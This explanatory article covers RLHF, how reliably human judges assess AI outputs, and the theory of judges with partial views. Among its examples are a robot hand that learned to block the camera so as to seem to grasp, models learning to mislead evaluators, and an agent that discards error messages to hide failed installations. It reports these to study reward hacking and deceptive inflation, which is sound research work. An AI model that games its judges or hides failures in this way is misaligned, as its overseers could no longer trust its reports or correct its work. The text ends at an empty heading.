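# Training AI on Human Judgments, and What Happens When the Judges Are Fooled or Overwhelmed

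## How human judgments become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the system so that its outputs score well on those predictions. OpenAI made the method famous with ChatGPT in 2022, and it remains a standard stage in building large language models, the systems that answer questions and write text and code. Developers use it because people can often recognise a good result even when nobody could specify one in a formula. However, the method trains the system to produce outputs that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of bad ones.

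In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and video-game players on human comparisons. One robot had to grasp objects, and human judges compared its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the work, describes this behaviour and the fix, which was to draw thick white lines into the scene so that judges could estimate depth. Judges had favoured clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and training made such clips more common, although nobody had programmed the robot to deceive anyone. Blocking the camera's view was presumably easier to learn than grasping.

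The same project shows why developers accept this risk. A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to define by joint angles and speeds. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which a judge made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, and said the resulting flip was less elegant.

### The training loop

For language models, the loop starts with a model that has learned to continue text and that developers have then tuned on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. This model produces two or more answers to each prompt in a set. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the outputs were video clips one to two seconds long.

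Judges then compare the outputs in pairs, and the recorded verdict on each pair is its label. Christiano and colleagues let judges pick a clip, call a tie, or say the two couldn't be compared, and dropped pairs of the last kind. Judges took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they usually reduce the answer to "A is better" or "B is better" before training.

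Developers then train a reward model on the labels to give any output a single score, with higher scores for outputs that judges would probably prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a score. Developers need it because reinforcement learning requires far more judgments than people can supply. In the 2017 experiments, the judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

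The system in training, called the policy because researchers treat it as a rule for choosing outputs, then produces new answers. The reward model scores them in place of human judges, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers may repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, also uses the labels as its target but adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

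### From comparisons to scores

Turning a pile of choices into scores requires an assumption about how choices depend on scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

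*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), uses a real comparison as its running example. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check recent sources, and the judge preferred that answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that judges would choose the Ramaphosa answer about 82 times in 100.

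Fitting penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's choice, which here is 0.20. If the judge had picked Zuma, the penalty would have been 1.70, and training would have pulled the two scores together or reversed them. The algorithm repeats this over thousands of pairs.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. A score of 2.0 means only that an answer should beat one scored 0.5, not that it is good. The labels are also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, because the judge has to choose even when every answer is wrong.

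The formula also implies that judges sometimes pick the lower-scored answer, but less often as the gap in scores widens, and almost never when it reaches 6. Christiano and colleagues thought this overestimated how reliable judges are. They assumed that a judge responds at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and lowers the 0.82 above to 0.79.

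Both versions treat error as noise, which averages out as labels accumulate, but a consistent bias remains. If judges reliably favour longer answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and more labels from the same judges reinforce that pattern. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, uses the same formula and warns that leaving systematic bias out of the model of a judge can produce poor inferences about what the judge prefers.

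### The penalty for drifting

Since the learned score is an estimate, an algorithm that pushes hard on it may find answers for which the estimate is badly off. The common safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training maximises

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, take the policy's own answers and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. The constant τ sets the price.

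Suppose the starting model in the example outputs Zuma half the time and Ramaphosa half the time, and the scores are the same as before. Without a penalty, the best policy always outputs Ramaphosa. With τ at 1, the best policy outputs Ramaphosa 82% of the time, and with τ at 3, only 62%. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves, but the reward model's scores still determine the direction. If the two scores were swapped, the best policy with τ at 1 would output Zuma 82% of the time.

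In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) leave the penalty out of their objective and instead correct the reward itself for uncertainty. They argue that restraints of this kind also suppress worthwhile improvements.

### What developers want, what judges approve and what training raises

Training on human judgments involves three distinct quantities. The true objective is what the developers want, such as a program that works, whether or not anyone can tell that it does. Approval is how judges evaluate an output under their working conditions. The training reward is the score the algorithm optimizes, usually a prediction of approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction and illustrates it unusually clearly for code.

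The researchers' true objective was a program that passes all of the benchmark's tests for its problem, 34 on average. Their judges, students experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program and wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. There were too few human verdicts on code to fit a reward model, so the researchers imitated the judges with a training reward that gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two judges. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

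The reward model's error is the gap between the training reward and human approval, and it is the easier gap to find. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system trained to raise its ROUGE score, an automatic count of word overlap with reference summaries. The system scored well, but its summaries were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could reject them.

The gap between approval and the true objective is the judges' own error. Having the output judged again does not expose that error, because new judges working under the same conditions will tend to make the same mistake. In the robot hand example, the reward model had predicted the judges well enough, but the judges were wrong about the hand. Claims of success need to be read with this in mind, since much of the evidence for RLHF concerns approval. Wang and colleagues cite the best-known result, from 2022, in which judges preferred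 the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model after RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. That result is impressive, but it doesn't show which model was more often correct.

Training acts on the remaining gap, between the training reward and the true objective, and both kinds of error contribute to it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the reward without serving the objective. They call it overoptimization when training continues past the point where a higher reward still means a better result.

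A gap between what judges reward and the intended goal need not do harm. In the racing game Enduro, judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car, although the game does not score that way. The agent trained on their judgments reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, because random exploration rarely produces a successful pass and the judges rewarded the steps towards one. A hand-written scoring rule is also only an approximation, and people's judgments are sometimes the better guide.

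### Verdicts that define the target and verdicts that measure it

So far, a judge has been "wrong" when a fact about the world contradicts them, but for some targets no such fact exists. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models, and asks which is better. If the aim is to write the poem that a particular reader prefers, that reader's verdict defines the target, and even an expert with unlimited time can't overrule it. The same is true of which of two jokes a person finds funnier.

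Whether a program works, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the judge thinks, so the judge's verdict is a measurement that can be mistaken. Fooling a judge here means giving them a false belief. Where an automatic check exists, developers can avoid this problem by using its result as the reward. Lambert describes this as the newest branch of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. Many questions of fact have no such check, so training on them still relies on judges.

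People can't be fooled in the same sense about which joke they prefer, but the label can still fail to capture what it is meant to measure. The judge may have clicked in a hurry. People's choices shift with how a screen displays the options, and Lambert notes that their preferences may also change over a long run of comparisons, while the reward model treats each comparison as independent. The judge may also have been the wrong person to ask, since one reader's favourite poem is a poor guide to another's. More troublingly, a system could raise its approval by changing what people like. The judgment would then be sincere and the label accurate, so any objection would have to be about how the preference was formed.

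Most requests to a language model mix the two kinds of target. Someone who asks about a medicine wants a clear explanation and a correct dose. The reader decides whether the explanation is clear, but the correct dose doesn't depend on the reader's opinion. The judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer. In the South African example, the preferred reply was more accurate, longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led the judge to prefer it.

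### When a verdict can stand for the truth

When a human verdict measures the target rather than defining it, developers can treat judges as a source of truth under four conditions: the judges can observe what matters, they have the skill and time to assess it, the cases they label resemble those the system will handle later, and the outputs have not been selected for misleading them.

The robot hand example did not meet the condition on observation, because a flat picture without depth cues did not show whether the fingers had closed on anything. Theorists call this partial observability. Christiano and colleagues also encountered it with their simulated robots, where the standard scoring rules penalised large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Judges can't see torques in a video, so the researchers openly removed that penalty before comparing results. This made the test fair, though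 the owner of a physical robot might care a lot about torques.

Judges can lack the skill or time to evaluate something well even when they can see everything they need. The 2017 method never learned to beat the first level of the game Q*bert from human labels, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were confusing and hard to evaluate. Wen and colleagues gave their judges three minutes to check an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the benchmark's answer key. Judgments of that quality cost too much to collect for every training example, so most labels are made under conditions closer to the three-minute limit.

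Even when every label is correct, a reward model can fail if the cases it learned from don't resemble the ones it later scores. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong on labels computed from the game's true score, all collected at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The labels covered only a beginner's play, so the reward model had to extrapolate to the play that came afterwards. Lambert gives the same reason for collecting comparisons on outputs from the current model or a close relative. Wang and colleagues observe that training itself causes this problem, because improving the policy changes which answers appear, and the reward model must then score answers less like those it learned from.

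The condition about selection is the easiest to overlook, because a judge can pass every ordinary test of accuracy and still fail it. Suppose a judge accepts all correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. On an easy task, where 80 outputs in 100 are correct, the judge approves 82, of which 2 are wrong. On a hard task, where 1 in 100 is correct, the same judge approves about 11, of which 10 are wrong. A policy trained on those approvals will mostly learn from the judge's mistakes. It will then produce more of the kinds of wrong output that the judge accepts, so the judge's error rate is likely to rise above 10%. This can happen without any intention to mislead, as long as the judge misses some kinds of error and the training procedure keeps whatever the judge approves. The judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. The people who watched the robot hand,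 for example, would probably have done well on a sample of its early, clumsy attempts.

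## How reliably people can judge AI outputs

People misjudge AI outputs even when nobody has trained the system to win their approval. How often depends on what they know, how much time they have, what they already believe about the system and how hard the output is to judge. But most published figures measure agreement between judges rather than accuracy, because researchers can calculate agreement without knowing the right answer.

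### Agreement between judges

Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* reports that human judges agreed with one another 81% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Part of any such figure is due to chance, since two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

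By that measure, agreement in published preference data is low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four judges compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five judges scored the answers in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and kappa was 0.389. Both figures use a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, judges disagreed about which answer was better and at least one saw more than a slight difference. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which makes the judges appear to agree more than they did.

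Low agreement doesn't always mean the judges were careless. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded what seemed to divide the judges, often finding several causes for one pair. Answer length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and a judge could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one. Yet a reward model trained on such data predicted about as clear a winner on disputed pairs as on pairs where the judges agreed.

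Judges also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets and found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions, so it would not average out. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent judges from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and the mean rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that some recorded answers express no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will supply an opinion when asked for one, and may give an unrelated answer months later.

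The 18.6% is not an error rate, because the harm ratings have no answer key to check them against. Removing judges at random would presumably flip some close votes too. Ghafouri and colleagues limit their claim to contested or value-laden questions, and accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Where a right answer does exist, agreement still doesn't show that judges have found it. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

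p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. Agreement of 81% then implies that p is about 0.89 or about 0.11, because two judges who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. The lower value is far-fetched, but judges' errors often aren't independent. If every judge trusts answers that cite sources, they will all accept the same false claim with a real-looking citation, and so agree perfectly while being wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, raise this objection to fact-checking benchmarks that use agreement as evidence of correct labels. To measure accuracy, researchers have to test judges on items whose answers the researchers already know.

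### Skill and time

Trained judges and members of the public often reach the same verdicts. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a comparison in which two groups judged 209 pairs of answers covering general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of training in the task, and the other was people hired from the general public. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie where the other saw a difference. The comparison had no answer key, so it doesn't show which group was right more often.

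Huang and colleagues had an answer key and judges closely matched to the material. They asked PhD-level specialists to check "deep research reports", long surveys of the scientific literature written by AI systems that search the web. Each specialist proposed six research questions from a field in which they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The specialist then labelled a sample of about 40 claims per report, chosen for importance and risk.

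A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error of a kind AI systems make, such as reversing cause and effect or generalizing a finding beyond the population studied. The rest were narrow claims the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists knew that the batches contained tests and that full payment depended on passing them. They were right on 60.8% of the test claims, despite reporting high confidence.

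The final test set contained 143 hidden claims, 120 with planted errors and 23 true, and the specialists judged 87 of them correctly. If the researchers scored them only on whether they called a claim supported, as they did with automated checkers, their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right, was between 28% and 47%. If the specialists accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the planted errors and missed 56, or 47%. If they rejected all 23, they caught 87 and missed 33, or 28%. The rate was probably near the top of that range, because specialists are unlikely to have rejected most of the true claims, which were simple and well sourced.

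The same specialists would score much higher on a more ordinary mixture of true and false claims. Among the other test claims, experts eventually judged 27% to be unsupported. A judge who accepts every true claim and catches 53% of the false ones would be right about 87% of the time on that mixture, compared with 61% on the hidden tests. The false positive rate, the share of false claims the judge accepts, is 47% in both cases, and it is more useful than accuracy for predicting what training on such a judge would reward.

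Time was probably as much of a constraint as knowledge. According to Huang and colleagues, checking a single claim can take hours, and one report may contain hundreds of claims. Experts spent more than 400 hours building the benchmark of 944 claims, or roughly 25 minutes per claim including later revisions. That is much longer than the three minutes Wen and colleagues allowed for a question about a long passage, but far less than some of the claims required.

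### Revising expert labels by audit

Since the first labels were unreliable, Huang and colleagues treated them as open to revision. In their audit-then-score procedure, an AI agent checks the same claims and must provide evidence wherever its verdict differs from the label. A specialist compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing label and either keeps the label or changes it. Huang and colleagues score the agent against the labels only after this review. Over three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

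The specialists alone were right on 87 of the 143 claims, and the agent alone was right on 104. After the audit, the specialists were right on 115, so the combination did better than either alone.

| Before the audit | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

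Specialists accepted most of the good corrections and resisted most of the bad ones. However, the procedure reopens a claim only when the agent disputes its label, so an error made by both the specialist and the agent went unexamined. Later rounds reduced this problem by bringing in an agent that made different mistakes from the one before.

Some of the gain may also have come from returning to the same claims with more time and familiarity. The three audit rounds took about half as much expert effort as the initial labelling, which is little for an improvement of 30 percentage points. Still, the final labels were wrong on about one hidden claim in eleven, even though specialists had up to four chances to label each one correctly.

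### Prior belief

The specialists in that study had reached their own verdict before they saw the agent's. A judge who already expects the system to be right and knows little about the subject is in a weaker position. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied such judges in an experiment with 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom.

Each participant worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had written or reworded them so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact text. Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, with the warning that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again.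 After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to receive six research guidelines that GPT-4 had written for checking the particular answer they were judging. They registered their three hypotheses in advance, all predicting that this group would do better.

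Participants with the guidelines answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without them 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying GPT-4's answer every time. Each participant had spent around 16 hours on research.

Some results suggested that the guidelines did harm. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly but significantly worse on all three measures, while there was no difference among the other 39. The researchers had not planned to test the two waves separately, so this result deserves little weight. In a planned secondary analysis of all participants, the group with guidelines also improved slightly less over the course of a question.

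Before seeing GPT-4's answer, participants typically gave the correct option a probability only a little above one half. By the end, they gave it considerably more. But on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants moved towards its answer when they read it, and on average moved further towards it after doing research that was supposed to expose wrong answers. They moved less than when GPT-4 was right, so they weren't deferring blindly.

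The participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. Participants commonly wrote that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4, and they took this as support for its answer. One had trouble understanding a legal question and leaned towards the AI because it was right more often than not. Domain experts thought that only 39% of the guidelines for the 12 wrong answers would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct option.

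Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect it explains. A careful person might also become more confident after finding nothing that contradicts an answer, since that is some evidence the answer is right. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, and a comparison group that hadn't seen it would have shown how far the answer distorted the search. Some of the questions may also have been too hard to answer with 20 minutes of online research.

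An earlier experiment by the same team had a similar result. In it, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with a language model that was right 75% of the time. Participants who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Others first read the model's arguments for both options, a one-turn version of a debate, and were right 73% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the work, reports that these arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

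These results conflict with a well-known 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in those conversations and 5.6 in the ones that ended in a wrong answer, and they were most accurate when they asked the model nothing. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy would be more accurate than the person or the model alone even if no one detected an error in the model's reasoning, but it would stop working once the model knew everything the person did.

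That reading is uncertain, since people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard. The pattern did not appear on a second task, with questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. On that task, participants had little prior knowledge to rely on, and Bowman and colleagues' original explanation, that people learned something by cross-examining the model, remains possible.

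The difference between these non-experts and the specialists in the audit study is therefore probably that the specialists had evidence of their own to compare with an agent's. They could often tell which was better. Most of the freelancers had no independent grounds for rejecting GPT-4's answer, and they rarely found any in 20 minutes of searching.

### Errors in expert answer keys

Developers check ordinary judges and trained systems against gold labels, the most trustworthy verdicts available. These labels often come from benchmarks that experts wrote and reviewed without much time pressure, but they still contain many errors when the items are difficult enough.

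FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review was under way. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

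According to the changelog, the update affected 19 of the 50 problems in the top tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the lower tiers (43%), so the errors were not concentrated among the hardest problems. Epoch AI removed 14% of the top-tier problems instead of correcting them, compared with under 2% of the rest. All of these problems are hard by ordinary standards, so the comparison doesn't show how common errors are in easy ones.

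SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task asks an AI system to fix a bug in real software, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently examine each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping those without serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they raised. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests or descriptions.

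The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that only one particular implementation could pass. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, 27.6% of the benchmark, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. That selection favors flawed tasks, because a test that rejects correct solutions will cause such failures. If all the other tasks were sound, flawed tasks would make up about 16% of the benchmark, which is the lowest figure the audit supports.

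Selecting tasks in this way also meant that the audit mostly looked for tests that wrongly reject good work, since these show up as failures that someone then investigates. An audit of failures will tend to miss tests that wrongly accept bad work, because the results look like successes. Wrongly accepting bad work is the more serious error when the verdicts become a training reward.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The company later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well, according to NeuronFeed's news summary *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

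These audits show that a reliable verdict can take a lot of effort. Three independent reviewers had passed every task in SWE-bench Verified, but some were flawed, which became clear only after strong models kept failing them. An AI-assisted review prompted the correction to FrontierMath. In both cases, experts missed the errors at first but, much like Huang's specialists, recognised them once something directed them to the right place.

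### Outputs that nobody has trained to persuade

None of these studies trained a system to win the approval of the judges it tested. Commercial models such as GPT-4 had already had some training on human feedback, but none of it used these judges or tasks. The error rates therefore describe how people handle mistakes that systems happen to make or that researchers plant.

Huang and colleagues modelled their planted errors on real failures, but did not search for the versions that specialists would accept. Training on approval does, in effect, search for those versions. If the study had done the same, specialists would probably have missed more errors. Experiments that measure judges' error rates before and after RLHF could show how many more.

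In their confirmation-bias study, Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, in which an AI system chooses an answer and argues for it to a human judge. They explain that Roger's original 2024 proposal also trained the system on how convincing judges found its arguments. They left that step out and agreed that including it would have made the test harder. Even without that training, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

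## Theory: judges who see less than the system does

An AI system often has information about its own work that the person judging it lacks. In 2016 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, gave the name "informed oversight" to the problem of rewarding good work despite this gap. In a simple case, a system asked for an original essay plagiarises one from an obscure book. To detect this, the judge might have to compare the essay with everything the system has read. Even a judge who writes and reasons better than the system could therefore reward the copy. If copied essays read better than the system's own, training on that judge's approval favours copying.

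Showing the judge more doesn't always help. Christiano later pointed out that a judge could observe everything the system observes and still understand it less well than the system does.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of one part of the problem, partial observability. The judge in the model is perfectly able to evaluate what happened but sees only some of it. Because the judge has no limits of skill or time, any failure must come from the restricted view.

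### How a run looks to the judge

In the main example, an AI agent types commands into a computer to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such chips. The judge sees only a log of the messages the commands produce, not the commands themselves. The agent can add a short instruction to the CUDA command to discard any error messages. The log then still shows a successful CUDA installation, but shows nothing if the installation fails.

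The judge cares about what really happened, and the paper gives each outcome a reward. Installing the drivers earns 1, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, where r measures how much the judge dislikes concealment. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. A run that installs the drivers and then visibly fails to install CUDA therefore has a return of −4, and the same run with the failure hidden has a return of −4 − r.

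If the judge saw all of this, RLHF would work in principle. Unlimited comparisons would reveal every difference in return between runs, and those differences determine which policy is best.

A judge who sees only the log has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief B(s | o), the probability that the judge gives to run s after seeing log o. The judge values a log at the average return of the runs that might have produced it, weighted by belief. For a run s,

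apparent return of s = sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | log of s) × G(s′)

where G is the true return. Two runs that leave the same log have the same apparent return, however different they were. The beliefs can be any probabilities that add up to 1, so the judge doesn't have to be a good statistician.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for this guess. It treats each label as a judgment of the run itself, so from unlimited comparisons it recovers the apparent return. If each run always produces the same log, training favours the policies with the highest average apparent return (J_obs), though the developers wanted those with the highest average true return (J). Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimization has the same problem.

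### Hiding an error message

Consider a log that shows the drivers installed and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1. Or it may have tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error, for a return of −4 − r. If h is the probability that the judge gives to a hidden failure, the log looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A visible failure is worth −4, and the judge can see that it is. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it when

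1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + r)

A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent arranged to discard errors. The two ways of installing CUDA therefore look different only when the installation fails, and the threshold doesn't depend on how often it fails.

When r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so a judge who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure will still train it to hide failures. The judge prefers a log that leaves a 20% chance that nothing went wrong to one that shows a failure. A stronger dislike of concealment lowers the threshold, to 1/2 when r is 5 and to 1/5 when r is 20.

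Suppose r is 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the judge thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. The average returns are then as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that discards errors, even though normal logging is worth more. Lang and colleagues also simulated this example with a range of penalties and levels of suspicion. The learned policy switched from discarding errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts.

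An agent can benefit from concealment even when it has done nothing wrong. In another of the paper's examples, some runs begin in a bad state that the agent didn't cause. The policy that looks best to the judge then gives up a later reward, because collecting it would reveal how the run began.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate the judge's mistakes by direction. A run's overestimation error is how far its apparent return is above its true return, and its underestimation error is how far it is below. An error that doesn't occur counts as zero. Averaging each error over the runs a policy produces gives two numbers for the policy, which can be compared with those of a truly optimal policy.

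A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return than the optimal policy. Discarding error messages in the example above fits this definition because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. A policy can meet the definition without any intention to deceive, as long as it gives the judge falsely favourable beliefs and training rewards it for doing so.

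A policy shows overjustification if it has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower average true return than the optimal policy. It reduces how much the judge undervalues its work, but gives up too much true return to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

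By Theorem 4.5, if each run determines its log, every failure of ordinary RLHF in this setting involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem compares a policy that has the highest apparent return but isn't truly optimal with a truly optimal policy that doesn't have the highest apparent return. The first must show at least one of the two problems relative to the second.

The proof is short. For any single run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so overestimation minus underestimation is simply the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

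average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

Replacing the truly optimal policy with the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Higher overestimation combined with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation combined with the lower J is called overjustification.

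*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this theory and restates the result as a bound. The judge's error must shift in the selected policy's favour by at least as much as that policy loses in true return. In the CUDA example, the error shifts by 1.5 and the loss is 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies when a judge accepts or rejects outputs that are simply right or wrong. The share accepted minus the share that is right equals the share wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. If training raises approval without producing more right answers, the judge must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Rejecting fewer right answers would be harmless here, but a higher false positive rate would not.

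The theorem doesn't show that a harmful gap will appear in any particular task, or how large it would be. Developers also can't rely on overestimation as a warning sign. The following numbers are invented, but they match the structure of one of the paper's examples. The best option is worth 10 but looks identical to one worth −100, so a judge who thinks them equally likely values both at −45. A mediocre option worth 5 looks identical to one worth 4 that occasionally goes badly wrong, and the judge values both at 4.5. Training selects the mediocre option, which is worth half as much as the best one. Since the judge slightly underestimates that option, an audit for exaggerated performance would find nothing. In another of the paper's examples, the selected policy is optimal even though the judge overestimates it.

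### When suspicion causes waste

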